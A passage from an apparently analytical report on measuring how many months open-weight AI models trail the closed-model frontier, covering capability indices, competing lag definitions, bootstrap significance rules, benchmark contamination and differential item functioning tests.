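CAISI fits its scale to individual tasks, and a model 200 points above another has three times the odds of solving a task. A 200-point lead therefore raises a 50% chance of success to 75%, and a 20% chance to 43%. One unit of capability in the earlier examples equals 200/ln 3, or about 182 CAISI points. Chess ratings use a similar scale, on which a 200-point lead means odds of about 3.2 to 1.

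The effect of an ECI point, by contrast, varies by benchmark because the slopes differ. Ten ECI points multiply a model's odds on WeirdML by 2.2 and its odds on ARC-AGI by 8.2. CAISI's interpretation is easier to explain, but it can be exactly right for every task only if all tasks separate models equally sharply, as the 1PL formula assumes. The item-level studies in the previous section had conflicting results on whether that assumption holds.

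Fitting individual tasks solves the splitting problem, since a task provides the same evidence whichever benchmark it belongs to. But unless the analyst adjusts the weights, a benchmark with 500 tasks has ten times as much influence as one with 50, even if the smaller one covers more important skills. The method also needs the result of every task, which developers seldom publish.

### The two Artificial Analysis indices

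Artificial Analysis' older measure, the Intelligence Index, is a weighted average and doesn't estimate difficulty, so within one version a model's score doesn't change when another model comes out. The chess-style rating for AA-Briefcase depends on comparisons with other models, but the index fixes this rating at its value on the day the model joined.

The drawback of this stability is that every new version starts a new scale. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions in 2026 up to November, including minor ones. Some kept the same tests but changed the graders. In August the company replaced the AI models that grade three of the benchmarks, and in September it replaced those that compare pieces of office work.

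Artificial Analysis designed its newer Progress Index to solve this problem by tracking capability on "one continuous scale". *AI Trends* describes the index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations, showing each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. The description leaves out three details needed to measure a lag with the index: whether an item is a question or a whole benchmark, how the fit handles revised tests, and whether old scores will change as new results arrive.

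The index has one clear advantage over the ECI. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and aims to use the same prompts and settings for all models, so differences between outside sources don't affect the scale. Keeping the tests consistent over time is harder, as the changes of grader show. Choosing each model's highest-scoring setting also tends to favour models that offer more settings, since each setting is another chance of a lucky result.

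### Treating a revised test as a new one

Zhang, Zhang and Xu needed a stable measure of capability for *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which studies how quickly AI models lose revenue to newer rivals. They collected archived copies of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard going back to April 2024. They found that its Intelligence Index was unsuitable for comparisons over time because, besides the changes between named versions, its scale had changed at least five times under the same name. After a change, the typical model's score was between 56% and 88% of its previous value.

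They went back to the separate benchmark results and treated each changed version of a benchmark as a new item. They compared consecutive copies of the leaderboard and started a new item if more than half of the models in both copies had different scores and the median change was at least one percentage point. After dropping items with fewer than 15 models, they had 40 items from 33 benchmark results.

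The fitting method is simpler than the ECI's. It converts each percentage to log-odds, the scale on which the logistic curve becomes a straight line, and then fits

converted score = α + λ × capability + random error

Here α is the item's general level, which serves as its difficulty parameter, and λ is its discrimination. The conversion stretches differences near the ceiling. A step from 98% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%, although on a small test the first step may be a single question. To limit this stretching, the method caps scores at 99.5%.

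This index also uses models to link its items. GPT-4o from May 2024 has results on 17 items spread over 2024 to 2026, and its capability is set as the zero of the scale. Linking items this way works only if a model's capability never changes, so Zhang and colleagues keep separate entries when a developer puts new weights behind an old name. The unit is one standard deviation of capability across the models that have a price. The frontier rose by about 1.03 units a year, and the typical uncertainty in one model's capability was 0.12 units, or about six weeks of frontier progress.

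Starting a new item after each revision is cautious because it doesn't assume that a repaired test is as hard as before. But most of the questions may be the same, and using that overlap would have made the link more precise. The one-point rule can also miss revisions that affect only some models. When Artificial Analysis revised its AA-Omniscience test in October 2026, index scores on that test fell by an average of two points, but the median fall was 0.6. The rule would have counted this as the same test, even though some models must have lost far more than others.

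As a check, Zhang and colleagues also joined the old versions of the Intelligence Index directly. They estimated one constant quality level for each model and, for each archived copy of the index, one factor that multiplied every model's score. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the one from the item-based scale. That is reassuring for broad comparisons, but a single factor multiplies every gap between scores by the same number, and revisions don't always do that. When version 5 replaced version 4.3, the gap between open and closed models grew fourfold, while the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest effort settings only doubled.

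## How is a capability score turned into months?

Once all models are on one scale, the analyst has to find the date when the frontier was at the trailing model's level. Frontier scores jump with each new release, so there is usually no frontier model with exactly that score. Definitions of the lag handle this differently, and their estimates for the same model can differ by months.

### One model, several dates

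Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. In May, Epoch AI's data put it at 151.6 on the ECI scale. Here are closed models that had led the scale since August 2025:

| Closed model | Release date | ECI | Difference from Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | +1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | +2.6 |
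| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | +6.1 |

The basic formula, lag = D − T, uses the first-crossing definition, which matches Kimi K2.6 with Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro came out 153 days earlier, so the lag is about five months.

But Gemini 3 Pro was almost two points better than Kimi K2.6. An analyst could instead measure the lag from the last frontier model that Kimi K2.6 beat. That was probably GPT-5 Pro, which came out on 7 October 2025 and scores 150.3 in Epoch AI's later data. The lag is then 6.4 months.

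scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, treats these two answers as the ends of a range. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, the range was 4.4 to 5.3 months. That calculation used a preliminary ECI of 155.5. Epoch AI later put Kimi K3 at 157.3, but the range stays the same because the model is still between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro.

A third approach replaces the jumps with a fitted trend line. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models that didn't reason at length before answering. In this newer data, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.0, a level the line reaches on 31 August 2025. The trend line thus gives a lag of 7.6 months, while first crossing still gives five months with the same data.

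The two results differ because the frontier was below its trend line in the autumn of 2025. GPT-5 was the best model at the end of August, with a score of 150.0, and no model reached 151 until November. The trend-line method puts GPT-5 Pro almost two months behind the frontier on the day it became the highest-scoring model.

Individual models often score this far from the line. Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next frontier model on each date. A score of 151 falls inside that interval from early June to early November 2025, which corresponds to a lag of 5.4 to 10.4 months for Kimi K2.6.

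scaling01 still prefers trend lines, because they don't favour either side and they show whether the gap is growing. They also hide real changes of pace. Fitting one line to American models and another to Chinese ones gave a lag of 6.1 months for Kimi K3, longer than either end of the range from individual models.

### Epoch AI's study of May 2026

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four months uses a fourth definition. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and finds the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the number of days between the two dates, and the four-month estimate is the average lag over the period.

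Epoch AI uses a bootstrap to decide what counts as significantly better. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the benchmark scores, in which some scores appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the whole index to each sample. If the open model beats an older frontier model in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up with that model.

The comparison is paired, so both models' scores always come from the same refit. This matters because much of the uncertainty in the ECI appears to move recent models up or down together. In the May data, Kimi K2.6 has an interval of 148.4 to 159.3 and GPT-5.4 Pro has one of 155.1 to 165.4. The intervals overlap by about four points, but a refit that raises both models by five points still leaves GPT-5.4 Pro ahead, so the overlap alone doesn't show that Kimi K2.6 might be the better model.

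The 5% rule gives the trailing side the benefit of the doubt, and the amount of doubt depends on the data. Epoch AI's published table doesn't include the individual refits, but a simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose the difference between two models' scores has a bell-shaped error. An open model then passes the test if it is no more than 1.64 standard deviations behind. For Kimi K2.6 on its release day:

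| Standard deviation of the difference | Largest deficit that passes | Last frontier model it plausibly matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 points | GPT-5 Pro | 5.1 months |
| 1.5 points | 2.5 points | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.3 months |
| 2 points | 3.3 points | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.5 months |
| 3 points | 4.9 points | GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.0 months |

Each lag runs from the last day before a significantly better model came out. Less precise scores make the lag shorter. This is a drawback of the rule, because testing open models on fewer benchmarks would tend to make them look closer to the frontier.

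Epoch AI reports that the average lag rises from four months to six if the open model's best estimate must exceed that of the closed model it is catching up with. This stricter rule is almost the same as first crossing, because it counts from the last day the frontier was below the open model. Two of the six months therefore depend on how the study handles uncertainty.

The average score gap over the same period was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Dividing that gap by the trend of 14 points a year gives 0.57 years, or about seven months, and the ends of the interval give 6 and 9.4 months. So a single study supports lags of four, six or seven months, depending on how lag is defined.

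Even the seven-month estimate combines two versions of the scale, because the 8-point gap comes from the May data and the trend comes from data that Epoch AI downloaded in September. In the May data, the frontier rose by 16.5 points between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or 12.3 points a year. At that rate, 8 points is almost eight months.

A lag converted from a score gap also jumps whenever the frontier score jumps. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.7 points. Dividing by 14 points a year, the lag rose from 5.3 to 6.6 months, while the lag by first crossing grew by three days.

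Epoch AI describes the four-month lag as slightly longer than the three months it found in October 2025. The October study's more exact figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, so the difference could easily be chance. The October study also averaged the lag differently, giving each ECI point the same weight, while the May study gave each day the same weight. The October study already counted an open model as having caught up when the difference in scores wasn't statistically significant. For example, DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126.

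### Lag on release day and lag today

First crossing can still give two answers for the same model, depending on which day the analyst counts back from. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with publicly available closed ones on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days earlier, which was the lag at release. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

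Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days at release to 93 days on 3 December because 29 days had passed. The model didn't get worse, and its lag would have grown just as much if closed models had made no progress. The lag at release measures how long the developer took to match a closed model, while the lag today measures how old the best available open model's capability is. EconoTimes reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to catch up, which matches Raschka's figure for 3 December, but it actually took 64 days.

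The lag also depends on the starting event. Counting from 23 October, when the model came out, instead of from the day its weights were released, would reduce the lag at release to 52 days. The October date is better for a customer who only wants to use the model, but the weights' release date is the relevant one for someone worried about uncontrolled copies.

The lag on a given day grows by one day every day until the trailing side releases a better model, then drops. If a developer releases a new model every 90 days, always 60 days behind the frontier on release, its lag will vary between 60 and 150 days and average 105. A daily average like Epoch AI's is therefore longer than an average of release-day lags calculated from the same scores. It also gives a longer lag to a group that releases models rarely, which is appropriate if the question is what people can use on a typical day.

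Newspapers often compare lags for models of different ages. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, a difference of 84 days. On their release days the lags were 175 and 64 days, a difference of 111 days. The difference shrank because Amazon had published Ergo's weights only on 1 December, so Ergo's lag had grown by 2 days since release, while Kimi's had grown by 29.

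### Past lag and future wait

All these lags look backwards, but people often want to know how long the trailing side will need to reach today's frontier.

If both sides improve steadily, the lag is the score gap divided by the frontier's rate of improvement, and the wait is the same gap divided by the trailing side's rate. The two are equal only if the rates are equal. For example, with a gap of 8 points and a frontier gaining 14 points a year, the lag is 6.9 months. The wait is also 6.9 months if the trailing side gains 14 points a year, but it is 9.6 months at 10 points a year and 4.8 months at 20.

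scaling01 made a forecast of this kind in July 2026. The fitted line for Chinese models reaches 161, the estimated ECI of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, on 7 March 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, compared with the backward-looking lag of 6.1 months from the same pair of lines. The 90% band around the Chinese line gives 8.7 to 14.4 months. Even this is too narrow, because it treats the score of 161 as exact. scaling01 had converted that score from Anthropic's own version of the index and gave it an interval of 158 to 166.

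We can answer the forward-looking question from past data only for gaps that have already closed. *How far behind are open models?* sets thresholds on 17 benchmarks, mostly at intervals of five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of them on 20 January 2025, so the lag on those thresholds is 4.3 months.

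The 4.3-month gap could be dated to September 2024, when the closed model was released, or to January 2025, when the open model was. The analysis uses the open model's date, because using the closed model's date would bias the recent figures. Suppose half of all gaps close after three months and the other half after twelve. Among thresholds that closed models crossed six months ago, only the three-month gaps have closed. An analyst who averaged those gaps would wrongly conclude that open models were catching up faster than before.

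Some gaps stay open for a long time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that, after 11 months, open models still hadn't matched o1's advance on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, so 11 months is only a minimum for that gap. A study limited to gaps that had already closed would have left it out.

The threshold method can also give a longer lag than first crossing does for the same model. A new open model may pass several thresholds at once, including some that closed models crossed long ago. In this analysis, Kimi K2.5 crossed a threshold on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 about ten months after closed models did, but it was less than ten months behind them because its score was above that threshold.

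The wait would change again if the leading side stopped. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up ideas from the leader. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the time needed to catch a leader that has halted is

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month and u is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Suppose a follower is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress from the leader, so u is 4. When the gap has halved, there is half as much left to borrow, and the follower moves at only 60% of its original speed. Near the end it moves at 20%. Catching up takes about 12 months, twice the lag.

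The model shows that a lag and a catch-up time can differ greatly, but it can't establish that the catch-up time is twice the lag. Gan took both figures, six and twelve months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and calculated the share of borrowed progress from them. In the full version of the model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 after two years, even though the capability gap hasn't changed.

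### What happens when the scale changes

The ECI's unit is arbitrary, though Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to mean the same at every level. When the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. An analyst could reasonably report either ECI points or hours, and the choice doesn't affect a first-crossing lag.

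The proof is short. Suppose a trailing model comes out on date D with score S, and frontier models with scores s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on came out on dates t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on. The first-crossing date T is the earliest tᵢ for which sᵢ ≥ S. Now replace every score x with f(x), where f is any rule that always gives a higher number to a higher score and the same number to equal scores. Then

f(sᵢ) ≥ f(S) exactly when sᵢ ≥ S

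The same frontier models meet the condition as before, so the earliest of them is the same and D − T doesn't change.

Epoch AI's 5% rule has this property too, because it uses only which of two models scored higher in each refit. Score gaps and trend-line lags don't have it, as the invented example from the first section shows. In that example, frontier models A, B and C scored 40, 55 and 70 at six-month intervals from January 2025, and trailing model X scored 52 in March 2026. Suppose every ten points double the length of task a model can handle, so that minutes = 2^(score/10). A, B, C and X can then handle tasks of 16, 45, 128 and 37 minutes.

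| Measure | Using points | Using minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Lag by first crossing | 8 months | 8 months |
| Lag from a straight trend line | 9.2 months | 10.8 months |
| Score gap | 18 points | 91 minutes |

Model B is the first to match X on both scales. But the frontier's progress is a straight line in points and a steepening curve in minutes, so a straight line fits the minutes badly and gives a different date. Fitting an exponential curve to the minutes would give 9.2 months again. A trend-line lag therefore depends on the combination of scale and curve, and an analyst has to justify both. Shifting the scale or stretching it evenly doesn't change a straight-line lag.

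The proof requires the same rule f for all the scores, so it doesn't cover cases where a new version of an index changes the order of the models, or where a faulty link raises the scores from one test relative to those from another.

### Noise, rare releases and hidden models

As with the invented model X, a small change in score can move a real model's first-crossing lag by months. Zhipu released its open-weight model GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026. In Epoch AI's May data it scored 149.94, just below GPT-5's fixed score of 150, so its lag was eight months. In the September data it scored 150.85, above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, so the first model to match it was now Gemini 3 Pro and its lag fell to 4.6 months. The 0.9-point change in score was much smaller than the uncertainty in that score.

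Reading the same two scores off Epoch AI's trend line gives 8.1 and 7.3 months. The trend line is therefore much less sensitive to noise in a single score, but it depends on the choice of scale and curve. It makes sense to calculate both estimates and treat a large disagreement between them as a warning.

An ordinary margin of error describes the uncertainty in a first-crossing lag poorly, because the lag can take only certain values. GLM-5.1 is so close to GPT-5 that its lag could be eight months, six months (if it beat GPT-5 but not GPT-5 Pro) or 4.6 months, but nothing in between. Calculating the lag separately in each bootstrap refit and reporting how often each value occurs is more informative. Epoch AI's May study gives an interval for the eight points but not for the four months.

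Luck inflates the best of several scores, so the date when a group of models first reaches a given score is too early on average. *How far behind are open models?* calls this a winner's curse. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a score early by luck and makes the lag look longer. A single lucky result from an open model makes the lag look shorter.

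The right models may also be missing from the data. The same analysis rejected a crossing if an untested model would probably have reached the score significantly earlier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the human researchers overruled some of them, always to include data it had rejected. yaroslavvb made a similar judgement about Solar Mini, a small model that the index ranked above clearly stronger open models from early 2024. All of these models scored near the bottom of a scale built from much newer tests, where the order is mostly noise.

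The uncertainty is larger still when frontier releases are rare. If a developer improves its models steadily but releases one only every six months, the date of first crossing can be up to six months after the developer reached that level, which makes the lag come out too short. Frequent releases reduce this error. The models just above and below Kimi K3 came out only 28 days apart.

Release dates hide any time that a finished model spends inside the company. If the frontier developer holds its model back for h₁ months and the trailing developer for h₂, then

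lag in development = lag in releases + h₁ − h₂

The two lags are equal if both developers wait equally long before releasing a model. scaling01 thinks American companies wait longer because they do more safety testing, which could add about a month.

The difference can be larger, as it was with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it to selected partners. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 puts at about the same level, was released to the public on 9 June. Amazon published Ergo's weights in December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5's release. If the February version was already that capable, Ergo was 280 days, or more than nine months, behind what Anthropic's staff could use.

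## What if the shared tests are contaminated or favour one model family?

A leaked question usually raises only the scores of the models that saw it. A leaked anchor item does more damage because analysts use anchor items to align the scales of two tests. An error in that alignment shifts the scores of every model that took the new test, including models that never saw the leaked question.

Suppose an old test and a new one share 20 anchor items. The analyst assumes these items are as hard as before and attributes any drop in their estimated difficulty to better models. But the answers to four of them have leaked, and those four now look three units easier. This lowers the average estimated difficulty of the anchors by 4 × 3/20, or 0.6 units. If the frontier gains a quarter of a unit a month, as in the earlier examples, every model on the new test looks 2.4 months more advanced than it is.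 A model that is really eight months behind appears to be only 5.6 months behind, even if its developer removed the leaked questions from the training data.

If the same four questions had been ordinary items in a 200-question test and only one model had seen them, that model might have answered two more of them correctly. Its score would have risen by one percentage point, equivalent to about five days, and the other models' scores would not have changed.

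The extra 0.6 units carry over to any test that analysts later link to the new one. Zhu fits ten anchor benchmarks first, then fits all the others to them, and warns that any defect in the anchors spreads through the whole scale.

### Who saw the answers

The effect of contamination on a measured lag depends on which models are contaminated. Suppose every question on an anchor test has a difficulty of 0. Today's leading model has a capability of 3, and the trailing model has a capability of 1, which the leading family reached eight months ago. If a contaminated model has memorised a fifth of the answers and answers the other questions with its usual accuracy, a model with a capability of 1 scores 78% instead of 73%, and its capability appears to be 1.3.

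| Models that saw the answers | Apparent gap today | Lag by first crossing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 units | 8.0 months |
| All models, old and new | 1.9 units | 8.0 months |
| Today's models, but no earlier ones | 1.9 units | 6.8 months |
| The trailing family only | 1.7 units | 6.8 months |
| The leading family only, old and new models | 2.2 units | 9.3 months |

If every model, old and new, has seen the answers, the questions look easier but the lag is still correct. If only the trailing family has seen them, the lag comes out more than a month too short. A leak that reaches all of today's models shortens the lag just as much, even though it hardly changes the gap between them, because the lag compares today's trailing model with older leaders that hadn't seen the answers.

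On a real index the effect can be larger, because the frontier moves in steps. In Epoch AI's May data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and had a lag of five months. If leaked questions had added 1.7 points to that score, its true score would be just below GPT-5's 150 and its lag would be 8.4 months. The leak wouldn't have to be extreme to add that much. For a model scoring around 50%, three to nine extra percentage points on each benchmark would be enough if the benchmarks had slopes between 0.08 and 0.21, as for WeirdML and ARC-AGI.

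### Items that favour one family

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is easier for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal capability. One family may do better on every item, and so have a higher average score, simply because its models are more capable, which isn't DIF. The advantage from DIF can be the same at every level of capability or vary with it. For example, a memorised answer helps weak models most, because strong ones would probably have solved the problem anyway.

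Item parameter drift is a change over time in an item's difficulty or discrimination, which amounts to differential item functioning (DIF) between earlier and later test-takers. An item can drift because it leaked, but also because the grader changed, the answer key was corrected, or many developers started training for the skill it tests.

The Mantel-Haenszel test is a standard check for DIF. The analyst sorts the models into bands of similar capability and counts how many models from each family answered the item correctly in each band. Here are invented results for one item and 60 models:

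| Capability band | Family P, right | Family P, wrong | Family Q, right | Family Q, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Middle | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 9 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The test combines the bands into a single odds ratio, where N is the number of models in a band:

odds ratio = sum of (P right × Q wrong / N) / sum of (P wrong × Q right / N)

This gives 5.35/1.35, or about 4. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. Models from family P have about four times the odds of success of equally capable models from family Q, so the item is about 1.4 units easier for P.

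If the item favoured neither family, P's models would give about 18 correct answers in total. They gave 22, which is 2.2 standard errors more. That passes the usual 95% threshold for a single item, but applying this threshold to 400 sound items would flag about 20 by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, the threshold has to be about 3.8 standard errors. With 180 models, an item with this fourfold advantage would have only an even chance of reaching that threshold.

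The number of models also overstates the evidence, because models from one developer share training data and methods. For example, a sample of 30 open models might include six from each of five developers. If the unexplained successes of models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, the sample provides about as much evidence as nine unrelated models (30 / (1 + 5 × 0.5)). A pattern specific to one developer's models can then look like a trait of all open models. A few dozen related models can therefore hide real differential item functioning (DIF) or suggest it where none exists.

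In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied the Mantel-Haenszel test to results from 81 models on 398 items of HarmBench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests. They set the test's threshold by simulating 5,000 sets of results in which no item favoured either group. When they compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar overall refusal ability, the test flagged 13 items. Only one item was still flagged when they matched the models separately for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

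Many of the 13 flags may therefore have come from combining different skills into one score. If a family is unusually good at withholding copyrighted text, the copyright items will seem to favour it when the analyst matches models on their overall scores. Programming items on a general capability index could likewise seem to favour a family that is unusually good at programming. Matching models on each skill separately can hide a real advantage, though, because it estimates each skill from the items under suspicion.

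Stewart and colleagues flagged no items for differential item functioning (DIF) when they compared closed models with open ones, even though closed models averaged 0.78 and open models 0.51. A large difference in scores can therefore occur without DIF. But they compared so few models that the result is only weak evidence that the items work the same way for both groups.

### Removing suspect anchors

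An analyst who finds a suspect anchor can drop it and link the tests through the others. This usually takes several rounds, because bad anchors also distort the capability estimates used to match models when checking the anchors. The analyst estimates capability from all the anchors, drops those that fail the check, re-estimates capability from the rest and checks every anchor again.

In the opening example, dropping the four leaked anchors removes the entire 2.4-month error and reduces precision only slightly. If the anchors' individual estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 units, the link error rises from 0.112 to 0.125 units, an increase equivalent to less than two days of progress.

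But the method works only if most anchors are sound, because it can only find items that behave differently from the others. If 12 of the 20 anchors had leaked, the eight sound ones would look unusually hard, and the analyst might drop them and keep the leaked ones. If all 20 had leaked equally, none would stand out, and the extra correct answers would look like capability.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, avoided the shortage of test-takers by using between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks. The models belonged to five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) and came from many owners. The researchers used the models from half of the owners to find items that favoured particular families. Within each topic and level of difficulty, they kept the half of the items with the least differential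 item functioning (DIF), then scored the other owners' models on those items.

The overall rankings changed little when high-DIF items were dropped, but close results often reversed. On four of the benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped places. When the same number of items from each topic and level were dropped at random, only 11% to 25% did. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, dropping high-DIF items had no more effect than dropping random ones.

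Such swaps can move a first-crossing lag by months. But Zheng and Yang found no family that consistently gained, so their results don't suggest that correcting for DIF would shift lags in one direction. All five families are open-weight, so the study can't show whether benchmarks favour open models over closed ones.

### What happened when Zhu dropped six benchmarks

Zhu's study of AI prices tested its anchor benchmarks for drift and measured the effect of removing the suspect ones. Its ten anchors link models released before July 2024 with later ones. Developers reported 40% of the scores on these anchors, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks, so the scores that put older and newer models on one scale are among the least independently checked.

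Zhu planned to look for contamination by comparing models released before and after each benchmark's publication. This was impossible for seven of the ten anchors, because almost every model in the data was newer than the benchmark. Zhu instead compared models by release year, correcting for ceiling effects, and could test nine anchors. The comparison flagged six: MMLU, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and the AI2 version of ARC (school science questions). The flags are consistent with contamination, but models from different years also differ in many other ways.

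In the August version of the study, dropping these six benchmarks gave the figures mentioned earlier, a rank correlation of 0.998 and a change of 0.49 log points a year in the price trend. Zhu revised the study in November, after finding that the last month of price data came from a different source from the rest. The correlation is still 0.998, but the revised effect on prices depends on how the calculation treats uncertainty in the models' capabilities:

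| Treatment of uncertain capabilities | Annual fall in log price, all ten anchors | Without the six | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the best estimates as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Draw many plausible values for each model (the planned method) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

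The change is large with two of the methods, but with the planned method it could be zero.

A first-crossing lag is safer than a price index because it depends only on the order of the models, but that order can still change substantially at a correlation of 0.998. Among the 496 models in the comparison, that correlation corresponds to a typical shift of about nine places, and a shift of two places was enough to cut GLM-5.1's lag from eight months to 4.6. Trend-line lags are less safe because they also depend on the spacing between models.

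The price result can't be converted directly into an error in months, because a lag doesn't depend on prices. Removing the six anchors cut the estimated price of extra capability by about half but changed the estimated growth in capability only slightly. When Zhu treated the best estimates as exact, the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all the anchors and by 1.55 without the six. The drift test grouped models by release year, so it doesn't show whether contamination helped the trailing family more than the leading one.

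### A benchmark with public and private parts

Private questions can provide the independent check that is missing when all the anchors are public. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta that includes this check by design. It has 820 original problems, 615 public and 205 private, which combine several kinds of reasoning but need little specialist knowledge. In one, a historian asks about a meeting mentioned in a letter dated 1955. A good answer points out that the letter is probably a forgery, because its letterhead includes a ZIP code, which the United States introduced only in 1963.

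The researchers fitted an item response curve to the results of 53 configurations, mostly AI models at particular effort settings. They then froze each problem's difficulty and discrimination, so evaluators can score a new model without refitting the scale. If evaluators re-estimated the difficulties each year, a public problem that every new model had memorised would just look easier. With frozen values, the new models' public scores would rise above their private ones, which would reveal the leak even if it had reached every developer.

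Patel and colleagues scored 47 configurations separately on the two parts. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.97, and no model had the advantage on the public part that contamination would produce. The median difference between a configuration's two scores was 0.13 GIM units, and the 95th percentile was 0.45. If the frontier gained a quarter of a unit a month, those differences would equal about two weeks and almost two months of progress.

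All 820 problems were still private when the researchers tested the models, so the check couldn't have found a leak. It instead gives a baseline for how far apart the two scores can be without contamination. A later leak that raised a score by less than a month or two of progress would be hard to distinguish from that variation in a single model.

The researchers plan to review any model whose scores on the two parts differ by more than twice the standard error of the difference, but this threshold is probably too low. Most models have a 95% margin of about 0.05 units on the full set, which implies a threshold of roughly 0.12 for the difference between the parts. The median difference without a leak was 0.13, so the rule could flag about half of all uncontaminated models. One likely reason the threshold is too low is that the margins were calculated as if five AI judges' marks for the same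 answer were separate evidence. Evaluators could instead compare a new model's advantage on the public part with the differences in the baseline.

If there is good evidence that models have memorised a public problem, Patel and colleagues plan to retire it, recalibrate the remaining problems and rescore the published results. This would keep old and new models on the same scale.

### Do open models do worse on private tests?

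*How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. On private benchmarks, the best open models about matched the best closed models from 8 to 10 months earlier. According to Gradient's *open vs closed model gap revisited*, Epoch AI has also noted that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise published scores.

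A longer lag on private benchmarks doesn't prove that public questions leaked, because public and private benchmarks often test different skills. A better comparison uses the public and private parts of the same benchmark. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 tasks in each part. OpenAI's models scored an average of 8.4 percentage points higher on the public part, Google's 5.2, Anthropic's 4.8 and open-source models 3.8. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.8 points lower on the public part.

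This is the opposite of what we would expect if leaks mainly helped open models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's models were contaminated. The public tasks may be easier for all models, and the difference for a single model that passes about half the tasks has a standard error of roughly three points. *MCP-Atlas* describes the differences as an audit signal, not evidence of contamination.

Several other causes could make open models look weaker on private benchmarks, and they should leave different patterns:

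| Cause | Public part of a benchmark | Private part of the same benchmark | Private benchmark of another skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | higher score | little change | little change |
| Training for the test task | higher score | higher score | little change |
| Distillation on similar tasks | higher score | higher score | little change |
| Serving errors | lower score | lower score | lower score |

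Training for the test task means practising the kind of problem in a benchmark without seeing its questions. A developer might generate thousands of similar problems, much as teachers in Kentucky and North Carolina shifted their lessons towards the state tests. The skill is real but may be narrow. If only the trailing family trains for an anchor benchmark's task, the benchmark will overstate that family's general capability, just as leaked questions would. A private portion of the benchmark with the same kind of question won't reveal the problem.

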